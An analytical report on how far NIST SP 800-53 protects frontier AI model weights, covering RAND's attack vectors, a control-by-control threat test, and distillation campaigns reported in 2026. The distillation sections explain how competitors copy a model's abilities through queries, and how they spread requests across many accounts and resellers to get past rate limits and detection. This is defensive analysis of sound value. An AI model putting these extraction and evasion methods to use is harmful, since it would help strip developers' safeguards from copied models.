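# Threats to AI model weights that NIST SP 800-53 leaves unaddressed

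## Model weights and the federal control catalog

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. A large language model can contain a trillion of them, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model. Developers who keep their weights secret rely largely on ordinary computer security. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a common source of suitable measures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote this catalog for computer systems of every kind. Much of what protects a payroll database or a set of blueprints will also protect a file of weights. But weights differ from other data in some ways, and the catalog does not address well a few methods of stealing them or the model's capabilities.

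### What weights are and where copies exist

A developer begins with an architecture, a fixed arrangement of calculations with places for numbers called weights. During training, computers run text, code and images through the architecture and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's predictions improve. The finished weights are therefore the product of the data, chips, electricity and engineering used to make them. RAND (2024), a US research organization whose report on securing model weights is widely used, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

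That difference makes theft attractive. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

A stolen copy also keeps its value longer than many stolen secrets. A company can reset a password or cancel a credit card, but it cannot recall a weights file, because the file works on any suitable machine without contacting its owner. The owner's usage rules and monitoring run on the owner's servers, so they don't apply to the copy. Newer models will reduce the copy's commercial value, but a model that can help someone plan an attack on a power grid can still do so after its competitors have overtaken it. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. That count is based on press reports about a Meta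 language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The running example from here on is a developer whose model has one trillion weights, also called parameters. Each weight is stored in 8 bits, or one byte, so the file is one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. The developer serves the model to the public through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send questions and receive answers. The developer has also fine-tuned the model on expensive expert data to make an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behavior. The adapter is 1 gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the base model.

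Copies of the model exist in many places. The first is in the training cluster, in the memory of thousands of accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs that hold the weights while they calculate). Hardware fails often at that scale, so the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, to a storage system. A training checkpoint is usually several terabytes, because training uses more bits per number and keeps extra values for each weight. Many checkpoints may remain in storage after training ends, and the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model.

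The weights are also on the inference servers, the machines that answer customers. If each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of memory, one working copy of the model fills at least ten of them, and a busy service runs many copies. Some of these servers are in the developer's own data centers, and others are in partner clouds, where another company employs the guards and administrators. Staff who modify or study the model need access too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (research into how a network computes its answers) as work that requires direct access to the weights. The adapter can travel separately, since engineers can attach it to the base model when they load it, and its 1-gigabyte file fits easily on a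 laptop.

RAND's analysis accounts for the size of large models' weights, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. But it also accounts for commercial use, which requires a model to be available online around the clock and so limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that hold it.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's cost figures and estimates of attackers' capabilities date from 2024, but its vocabulary has lasted. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government information security specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included an attack if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts testified to cases that were never made public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Most of the vectors, such as unpatched software,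 stolen credentials, wiretaps, bribes and armed break-ins, would be familiar to any security officer. RAND also lists extra copies with weaker protection as a separate vector, which is a good reason to keep an inventory of checkpoints and adapters.

Five of the vectors are specific to AI. An attacker can exploit existing flaws in machine-learning software, plant new ones in its supply chain, or write a prompt that causes the server to run the attacker's code. Without compromising the servers, an attacker can also use the model's answers to compute some of its weights (parameter extraction, which RAND calls model extraction) or to train another model (distillation). The experts agreed that the feasibility of these attacks was highly uncertain, and RAND asked for more research on it.

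RAND sorted attacking operations into five categories of increasing capacity: amateurs, professionals looking for easy targets, criminal syndicates and insiders, routine operations by leading state agencies, and top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies. Experts helped score each attack vector from 1 to 5 in each category for how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the corresponding category. A measure against a particular vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker categories and higher for states, so measures against them begin only at SL4 or SL5. The scores roughly represent the center of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more closely about criminals than about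 states.

In later work on SL5, the most demanding level, Thiergart and colleagues describe an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. They wrote their requirements as amendments to SP 800-53, partly because high-security organizations typically use it and partly because readers can easily see what is new in that format. One of the requirements is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

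### How SP 800-53 works

Federal agencies must protect their information with controls from SP 800-53, including on systems that contractors run for them. National security systems are subject to separate rules. Everyone else, including an AI developer that serves the public, can use the catalog voluntarily.

The catalog has 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, PS for personnel security, and SC for system and communications protection. A control is one requirement within a family. SC-7, for example, covers protecting network boundaries. A control enhancement is a numbered addition that strengthens a control or makes it more specific. SC-7(10), for example, adds a requirement to prevent exfiltration, the removal of information from a system. An organization that selects an enhancement must also implement the control it belongs to. NIST numbered the items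 in the order it added them, not by importance.

SC-28, "Protection of Information at Rest", has two blanks for the organization to fill in. The first follows the words "Protect the" and is what NIST calls a selection, in which the organization picks from a fixed list: confidentiality, integrity or both. The second follows "of the following information at rest" and is an assignment, which the organization fills in as it likes. The developer in the example might choose both confidentiality and integrity and write "all checkpoints, serving files and adapters of the model". Assessors then judge the developer against the completed sentence. If the developer carelessly writes only "the production model file", the SC-28 assessment won't cover its training checkpoints or its valuable adapter, and the developer can still pass.

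In the discussion that follows the requirement, NIST defines information at rest as information "not in process or in transit" and gives examples of suitable protection, such as encryption, scanning of shared files and offline storage. Weights in an accelerator's memory are in process for as long as the service runs, so SC-28 does not cover them, whatever the developer writes in the blank.

The SC-28 entry lists three enhancements and several related controls, including SC-8 for information in transit and SC-12 for cryptographic keys. SC-28(1) requires encryption, SC-28(2) requires the organization to move chosen information offline, and SC-28(3) requires protected storage for the keys, for instance in dedicated hardware. Offline storage would suit old checkpoints well, but it can't protect the copy used to serve customers, which has to stay online.

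### Baselines, overlays and the authorization boundary

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) provides a method for selecting controls from this long catalog. An organization first rates the harm that would follow if its system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, giving each a rating of low, moderate or high. The highest rating determines which of three baselines, or predefined sets of controls, the organization starts from. The developer of the trillion-parameter model would rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality as high, so it would start from the High baseline even if a day's outage did little harm.

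SP 800-53B lists the controls in each baseline. AC-4, which governs where information may flow, is in the Moderate and High baselines. AC-2(12), which requires monitoring accounts for atypical usage, is only in High. AC-3(11), which restricts access to particular types of information, is one of many controls in the catalog that are in no baseline, so an organization that wants it must choose to add it.

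The name "High" refers to the harm a failure would cause rather than the strength of the attacker. NIST lists several conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats (patient, well-funded intruders who usually work for states). An organization that faces either will probably need more controls from the catalog. RAND's levels, by contrast, rise with the attacker's capability. The owner of a leading model has reason to worry about both foreign intelligence services and its own staff, and it could implement the entire High baseline and still fall well short of SL4.

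NIST expects organizations to tailor the baseline. They fill in the blanks, add controls, replace impractical ones, and may drop a control if they record a defensible reason. An overlay is a published set of such changes for a whole class of systems, which saves each owner from repeating the work. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to write overlays for AI, which federal agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026. The project's planned scope includes model weights, and one of its five planned overlays is for AI developers. As of October 2026, NIST had posted a concept paper and an annotated outline for one use case, predictive AI. A developer of large language models therefore has no finished NIST overlay to adopt and must do its own tailoring or borrow from drafts such as that of Thiergart and colleagues.

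An organization selects controls for a particular system, and the authorization boundary encloses the people, machines and data that the system's owner is responsible for. A developer that runs its own data center can draw the boundary around the building. If the developer also keeps weights on a partner's cloud, the cloud company may guard the doors and maintain the network, and the developer can inherit those protections as what NIST calls common controls, without implementing them itself. The developer still has to judge whether they are good enough for the weights. A boundary that excludes the partner's copy leaves out a complete copy of the model, which is as useful to an intruder as the developer's own.

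The current version of the catalog, Release 5.2.0, dates from August 27, 2025. NIST (2025) issued it in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, aiming to make software updates and patches safer and more reliable. The release adds one control, SA-24, and two enhancements, SA-15(13) and SI-2(7). It also revises a third enhancement, SI-7(12), and expands the discussion of several other controls, but leaves the baselines unchanged. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a running log last updated in July 2026, shows no later release. Developers protecting model weights are therefore still working with what is in substance a 2020 text.

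### What the catalog takes for granted

The controls rest on assumptions about protecting information that NIST implies in its wording rather than lists as premises. Information has an owner, and NIST counts "information owners or stewards" among the people for whom it wrote the baselines. Access is either authorized or unauthorized, and a security program exists to stop "unauthorized access, use, disclosure" and similar acts. Loss happens when a copy or a disclosure crosses a boundary, which is why SC-7 has organizations monitor the edges of their networks. These assumptions fit a file of weights on a disk very well, but they fit a model that answers the public much less well. Each threat to such a model therefore needs its own check against the controls, which may find it covered, not selected, in need of tailoring, missing or out of reach.

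A developer clearly owns its model's weights, but ownership of the model's capabilities is less clear. Skill at finding software bugs, for example, is not a separate file that the developer could name in the blank in SC-28. The skill appears in the model's answers, which customers receive and keep. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model's outputs as critical assets because an adversary could use them for distillation or reverse engineering. That is workable in the setting they mainly have in mind, a laboratory that uses its model for internal research on a network with no outside connections. It is harder to apply to a public service, whose purpose is to provide outputs to customers.

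Authorization is also hard to define. A customer with a valid account may send any question the service accepts. A competitor who wants material for distillation opens the same kind of account and sends many more of the same kind of questions. The developer can forbid this in its terms of service, and the catalog's phrase "unauthorized use" could cover violations of such a rule. But a password check only identifies the user and can't show what they will do with the answers.

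Another assumption in SP 800-53 is that a loss crosses a boundary. For SC-7(10), NIST suggests, among other techniques, looking for departures from the volume and types of traffic that an organization expects. A terabyte of weights leaving the network would be such a departure, but answers to customers are expected traffic. A million answers of a thousand words each amount to roughly 6 gigabytes of text, less than one percent of the size of the weights, and would look like ordinary business if spread over some months and a few thousand accounts. A competitor that collects these answers may end up with much of what made the model worth protecting, even though the weights never move and every boundary device works as intended.

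## How to test a threat against the catalog

To find out whether SP 800-53 addresses a threat to weights, a developer has to compare a specific attack with the text of specific controls. The results can help other companies too. NIST maps its controls to other organizations' standards and expects to use the gaps it finds to improve the catalog.

### From attack to verdict

The developer first writes down the attack as a series of actions. "Theft of weights" is too vague to test, because copying a file from storage, reading a chip's memory and querying a public API need largely different defenses. A usable description includes which copy of the weights the attacker wants, how the attacker reaches it and how the data gets out.

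Next, the developer marks the actions that use authorized access, because many controls only check whether an account may do something and have no further effect once it passes. A paying customer, for example, has permission to send each of their questions. If a thief uses an administrator's password, the developer should note both that the thief has no permission and that the storage system can't distinguish the thief from the administrator.

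For each action, the developer then looks for controls that would stop or reveal it. This means reading each control's requirement, since its title can mislead. An alarm protects the weights only if someone acts on it before the copying ends. A 4-terabyte checkpoint takes just under an hour to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so staff who review the logs once a week will discover the theft too late to stop it.

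The developer then checks whether each control is in the High baseline, because most of the catalog is not. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online listing, has 147 entries in the access control family, including a few that NIST has withdrawn. Only 46 of the 147 appear under the listing's High filter. AC-2(7), which deals with privileged user accounts, is in no baseline.

The required controls also depend on whose baseline the developer uses. SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration, is in none of NIST's baselines, but ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists it in the High baseline of FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. A cloud provider with FedRAMP High approval therefore has to implement a control that a developer following NIST's High baseline can leave out. Below, "High" means NIST's baseline.

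The next step is to fill in the values that a control leaves to the organization. AC-2(12), for example, has the organization define atypical usage of an account. On a payroll server, that might be logins at odd hours or from unfamiliar places. A developer protecting weights could add any reading of a checkpoint by an account that doesn't belong to a training or evaluation job. Limits on volume need more care, because an alarm set at 100 gigabytes a day would catch someone copying the 1-terabyte model in an afternoon but miss the same person taking the 1-gigabyte adapter.

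The developer can now give the threat one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Covered | A control in the High baseline meets the threat as written. |
| Not selected | A suitable control exists, but it is not in the High baseline. |
| Needs tailoring | A control works against the threat only with values chosen for weights. |
| Missing | Someone could write a suitable control and an assessor could check it, but the catalog has none. |
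| Out of reach | Nothing the owner does inside the authorization boundary would stop the loss. |

"Needs tailoring" is narrower here than tailoring in NIST's sense, which includes adding and dropping controls. Many controls have blanks, so a blank alone does not justify the verdict. If the value a careful security officer would choose for a payroll database also works for weights, the threat is covered. If a control is outside the baseline and would also be useless without weight-specific values, the verdict is "needs tailoring", since adding the control would not be enough.

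When a developer finds no control for a threat in the catalog, the threat is "missing" if a control could exist and "out of reach" if one could not. An assessor can inspect a machine, a setting or a written procedure. But what a former researcher remembers about training the model is out of reach, because the developer can't find or erase that knowledge by inspecting its systems or changing their settings.

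An attack usually involves several actions, and they may get different results. The attack fails if the attacker can't complete an action that can't be skipped or replaced, so the developer takes the result most favorable to the catalog among those actions. This rule works for judging the catalog but not for defending a data center, where a developer facing a foreign intelligence service would want to block several of the actions in case one control fails.

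Finally, the developer records whether any product can meet the requirement today. This record should stay separate from the verdict because a gap in the catalog and a missing product have different remedies. NIST can add a requirement to its catalog, but the developer is no safer if no manufacturer sells equipment that meets it. A product may also be on sale for years before any standard calls for it.

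### A stolen checkpoint

Suppose an attacker wants a 4-terabyte training checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model. The attacker sends a convincing email to a storage administrator, who types a password into a fake login page. The attacker uses that password to log in from outside, finds the checkpoint, copies it to another machine on the developer's network and sends it out from there. The developer authorized none of this, but everything after the login looks like an administrator's work.

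| Action | Controls in the High baseline | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with the stolen password | IA-2(1) | Require a second proof of identity for privileged accounts |
| Open the checkpoint | AC-3, AC-6 | Limit each account to the files its work requires |
| Copy it to another machine | AC-2(12), SI-4(2) | Report unusual use of the account in near real time |
| Send it out | AC-4, SC-7(5) | Block traffic that nobody has specifically allowed |

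IA-2(1) could stop the attack at the login. It requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, so the password is useless without a second factor, such as a hardware key that the administrator carries. Codes sent by text message are weaker, because the attacker can collect the code through the fake page too and use it straight away.

An attacker who gets past the login is still limited by the account's permissions. An administrator may need to replace disks and free up space without needing to read a checkpoint. In sample guidance for AC-6, the control on least privilege, NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines and inference services their own identities and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. If the developer does this, software reads the checkpoints and people rarely have to, so a person's account that starts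 reading one stands out.

The High baseline also includes SC-28(1), which requires encryption of stored data. Encryption would defeat a thief who carried off the disks. But a storage system normally decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it, and this thief is using such an account.

A stolen administrator password is a "covered" threat. It endangers model weights in much the same way as a payroll database, and the same controls address both without special parameter values for weights. Suitable products have been on sale for years. Most of RAND's attack vectors are similarly ordinary. The catalog won't cover all of those equally well, but a developer that loses weights through one of them should examine its own practices before asking NIST to change the catalog.

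The result changes if the administrator is the thief, because the administrator logs in with their own credentials and hardware key. If the job includes moving checkpoints between storage systems, the account has permission to read them, and monitoring may show nothing unusual. AC-3(2), dual authorization, addresses this threat by requiring two people to approve an action such as copying protected files out of storage. No baseline includes AC-3(2), which is consistent with NIST's warning that the baselines do not address insider threats. The verdict for the dishonest administrator is therefore "not selected", and the developer can fix the problem by adding the control.

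### What published gap analyses have found

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveys widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices. It examines where the standards' assumptions about network layout, enforcement points and visibility fail in an AI data center. To keep the problem manageable, it covers only data centers that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models, so its results don't extend to inference servers.

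The foundation's main finding is that the common standards were never meant for AI training, although many of their control families remain applicable and even foundational. It identifies six main gaps:

- Most traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside it, so defenses at the perimeter see little.
- An intruder in the management network, which controls firmware and job scheduling, can spread through the whole cluster.
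- Buyers depend on a few hardware vendors and on the firmware in every component.
- Existing standards do too little for the integrity of checkpoints and for access to them.
- Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data.
- Data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off, except for classified work.

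These gaps would get different verdicts. SP 800-53 has a control for emanations, PE-19, but it is in no baseline, so that gap is "not selected". NIST already requires monitoring, so the monitoring gap is largely a lack of tools fast enough for the traffic. The same is true of accelerator fabrics, the high-speed networks that join the chips, where the foundation reports that the usual points for inspecting and blocking traffic don't exist. If NIST set a stricter requirement to inspect that traffic, the developer could not buy a product that meets it.

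On checkpoints the foundation seems to me to overstate the problem, at least for SP 800-53 and for plain copying.

The foundation advises treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong integrity and access controls. The catalog includes both kinds of control, and the developer mostly needs to apply them to every checkpoint, as the stolen-password case shows. The foundation also recommends starting from NIST's High baseline and documenting where accelerator and management networks need substitutes for the usual controls.

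In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) instead compared AI data centers with supercomputers. NIST had already divided supercomputers into four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and helped write an SP 800-53 overlay for them. Guo and Tomlinson looked for differences in each zone. In an AI data center, for example, the access zone contains a gateway that takes requests for the model and returns its answers, and the storage zone relies heavily on object storage, which handles huge numbers of files cheaply.

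Guo and Tomlinson used these differences to draw up 14 headings of threats and challenges, including distillation through the gateway and data left behind in accelerator memory, and six groups of recommendations. The comparison is useful for finding exposures that supercomputers did not have. But a "gap" here is a difference between two kinds of computer system, and SP 800-53 may already have a control for it. They do not match their threats to individual controls, so a developer would still have to do that.

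The draft's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a related effort. Guo and Tomlinson still list supply chain and insider threats among the dangers, so a hasty reader could think the draft covers them fully. These omissions are serious for weights because a state may find it easier to bribe an engineer or tamper with a chip than to break in over the network. NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that there is a lack of established standards and best practices specifically for AI data center security.

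### Coverage scores and common errors

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* summarizes SP 800-53's coverage of AI requirements as a single percentage, which would be easier to use than a list of verdicts. The matrix is a set of 243 requirements for AI systems from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Open Security Architecture, a separate organization, estimated how well SP 800-53 addresses each requirement, and its estimates average 74.4%. It rated coverage as full for 37 requirements, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for 2.

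A developer can learn very little about weight theft from the average. Requirements on clock synchronization, automatic screen locks and fire protection count as much as requirements on protecting models. Because the average covers 243 items, a complete failure on one can lower it by at most 0.4 percentage points, even if that failure is what lets someone steal the weights. The comparison is also with the whole catalog, so a control can earn credit even if it isn't in any baseline. Open Security Architecture describes the scores as informed estimates and says qualified assessors should validate them before anyone uses them for compliance.

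Some of the explanations don't match their requirements. The one for "Model Signing/Ownership Verification" is about privacy and personal information, the one for source code management is about monitoring models while they run, and the one for hardening models against adversarial attack is about who may access the weights. The scores for these entries may therefore measure something other than what their titles describe.

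The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) publishes its own comparisons for a later version of the matrix, with counts of full gaps, partial gaps and no gap. Its table covers five frameworks, but not SP 800-53. The Alliance found that AIC4, a German catalog for AI cloud services, had no gap for 85% of the requirements, compared with 7% for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST framework is general guidance on managing risk, so its low score against a detailed list of controls is unsurprising and doesn't make it a bad framework.

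Percentages of this kind encourage people to match on keywords, which can produce both false gaps and false coverage. Open Security Architecture counts the matrix's extension of visitor controls to "sensitive AI facilities" as a gap, but a visitor log works the same way whatever the computers in the building do. SC-7(10) shows how keyword matching can produce false coverage. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, the requirement begins "Prevent the exfiltration of information", and the only blank to fill in is how often to test. Read literally, those words cover every possible theft of weights. To judge whether the control would work, the developer has to say what it would do at a particular step of a particular attack, and how a test would show that it had done so.

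Another common error is to count an unselected control as protection. SP 800-53 does offer a suitable control against dishonest administrators, AC-3(2), which can require a second person to approve a copy of the weights, but a developer can implement the whole High baseline without it. The developer's own security plan is the place to check, because it records the controls the developer has chosen.

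People also mistake poor implementation for a gap in the catalog. Suppose an engineer exempts an administrator account from multi-factor authentication during an outage and forgets to undo it. An attacker who later uses that account is exploiting the developer's failure to meet IA-2(1), which a new control would not fix. NIST wrote the catalog to address both the strength of protections and the confidence an organization can have in them, and it includes controls for finding such mistakes, such as regular assessments and penetration tests. The distinction matters after an incident because a company may prefer to blame the standard rather than admit that it didn't follow it.

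### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's overlay project could eventually do much of this work for developers, but it is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline instead. The outline describes five planned documents: an overview and overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. NIST promised drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026), and final versions of all five documents in 2027 if resources allow. It had posted neither draft by October 20, 2026, when it changed the project's name from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS.

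The outline's method resembles the procedure above. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, maps the attacks to SP 800-53 controls, identifies which controls an organization should already have, and tailors controls for each use. It also asks readers to point out gaps that need new controls.

NIST's outline treats AI systems as moderate-impact and assumes the Moderate baseline is already in place. That may be reasonable for NIST's examples, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, but the baseline is too low for a frontier model's weights. An overlay built on Moderate would have to add AC-2(12), for example, which could reveal the thief in the stolen-checkpoint case. NIST invited alternatives and said it intends to revisit the assumption.

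The outline's 11 sample entries also change little in the controls themselves. NIST adds to the discussion that accompanies each control, but it suggests a value for a blank in only one, vulnerability scanning, and changes none of the requirements. Discussion helps a developer who wants to do well, but assessors judge developers against the requirement. For SC-7(10), NIST notes that the Moderate baseline omits the enhancement and that the frequency of exfiltration tests may depend on how sensitive the data is, without suggesting a frequency. These are early samples, and the finished overlays may be more specific.

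The developer overlay, planned as NISTIR 8605C, is the one most relevant to weights. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it is meant to connect SP 800-53 with SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI, and AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. SP 800-218A already identifies the security-critical model artifacts, so the overlay could specify which controls apply to each. NIST describes the mapping as "resources pending" and says that organizations will not have to use any of the overlays.

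## Copying a model's abilities through queries

A competitor can copy much of what a model does by training its own model (the student) on the original model's (the teacher's) answers. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is illicit when the teacher's owner forbids it, as the leading American developers do in their terms of service.

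### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a competitor wants to copy the trillion-parameter model's skill at fixing software bugs. It first collects prompts, such as thousands of bug reports from public projects, and writes variations of them. The choice of prompts matters because the student mostly learns the skills the teacher uses to answer them. The competitor then sends the prompts to the developer's API, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for instance by testing whether each proposed fix works.

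Next, it trains the student to write what the teacher wrote. The student reads a prompt *x* and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Call the tokens of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on, and let q be the probability that the student gives to a token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

Loss from text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

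If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss, which falls to 0.69 once training raises the probability to 0.5. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, train their students with this loss and describe it as common practice. The method requires only the teacher's text, which every customer receives.

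A competitor learns more from each answer if the API also returns the teacher's probabilities. Let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to a possible token v. The loss then counts every possible token at each position, weighted by how likely the teacher was to choose it:

Loss from probabilities = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a competitor is training a student model to copy a teacher model, and the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A written answer contains only one of those tokens, while the probabilities give the student information about all three. When the student trains on the probabilities, the training loss is lowest if its own probabilities match the teacher's. The same is true on average when it trains on written answers, because the teacher normally picks tokens according to its probabilities. If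 the competitor asked the same question 1,000 times, the most likely token would usually appear in 67 to 73 percent of the answers. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

The competitor can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, and the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria. If the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8, training makes the student more likely to write answers like the last two, which scored above the average of 5, and less likely to write answers like the first two. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards for its own attempts instead of imitating examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the Chinese AI company DeepSeek using Anthropic's model, Claude, in this way. Hiding the teacher's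 reasoning or altering its prose does little to keep competitors from copying its ability to grade, because a grade can be a single digit.

The student learns to behave like the teacher on the kinds of questions the competitor asked, but it doesn't acquire the teacher's weights or architecture. A student might have 30 billion weights instead of a trillion, and nobody could show the copying by comparing the two files. Parameter extraction, a different attack, does recover some weights. Skills the competitor never asked about and the teacher's refusals may not carry over. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep safeguards such as those that prevent people from using a model to develop biological weapons.

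Keeping the adapter secret doesn't stop a competitor from copying what it adds, because those abilities show up in the fine-tuned model's answers. Copying is also cheap. At 1.5 cents per thousand tokens, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $480,000. The competitor would still need chips to train its own model on the answers, but it would avoid much of the trial and error that went into the original.

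### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which made more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it found that the companies used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

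All three companies tried to copy Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces training examples that include the reasoning steps.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns mainly through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with the company's public product plans, and noticed that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within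 24 hours of the model's release. A link to a specific employee is stronger evidence than a match with a product schedule. Outsiders can't check either kind of evidence, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records.

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 each. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, which a programmer with an ordinary subscription could easily exceed. Some accounts were used much more heavily, though. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and even 999 accounts would have had to average more than 3,400 exchanges each to reach Moonshot's total.

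Of two later cases, one was below that average and the other above it. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* describes a campaign of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. That is more than nine times the total for the three companies in February.

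| Case | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 667 in total |
| OpenAI's July case | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in two days |
| Alibaba's busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 in a day |

At these average rates, a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day would have stopped none of the campaigns. A limit of 500 would have interfered with Alibaba's busiest day, but the operators could have kept up the same pace with about 6,000 accounts. Limits on individual accounts do little except make a campaign more expensive, because the operators have to pay for more accounts.

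The US government added its own accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Much of the advisory describes how the companies get access to the models. They spread their requests across the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and aggregators, which offer many models through one interface and automatically obscure who is asking. They also use gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations" and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If a developer blocks one route, software switches to another. The agencies also say that the companies test the quality of the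 answers they collect to detect whether a developer has started tampering with them.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American developers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and compare activity with other model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. The agencies' warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would produce. These signs fit accounts like Alibaba's much better than the ones OpenAI found in July, which sent four prompts each.

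### How much distillation explains

NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because a company could want the data enough to run a large campaign even if its model would have been almost as good without it.

In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before either of those models came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the list can't be accurate for the original R1, which first made DeepSeek famous.

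Anthropic makes a somewhat more careful claim, that its rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models. It also has an interest in whether this is true, because it competes with these companies and supports US restrictions on selling them advanced chips. Those restrictions would look less effective if Chinese developers caught up mainly through their own ingenuity.

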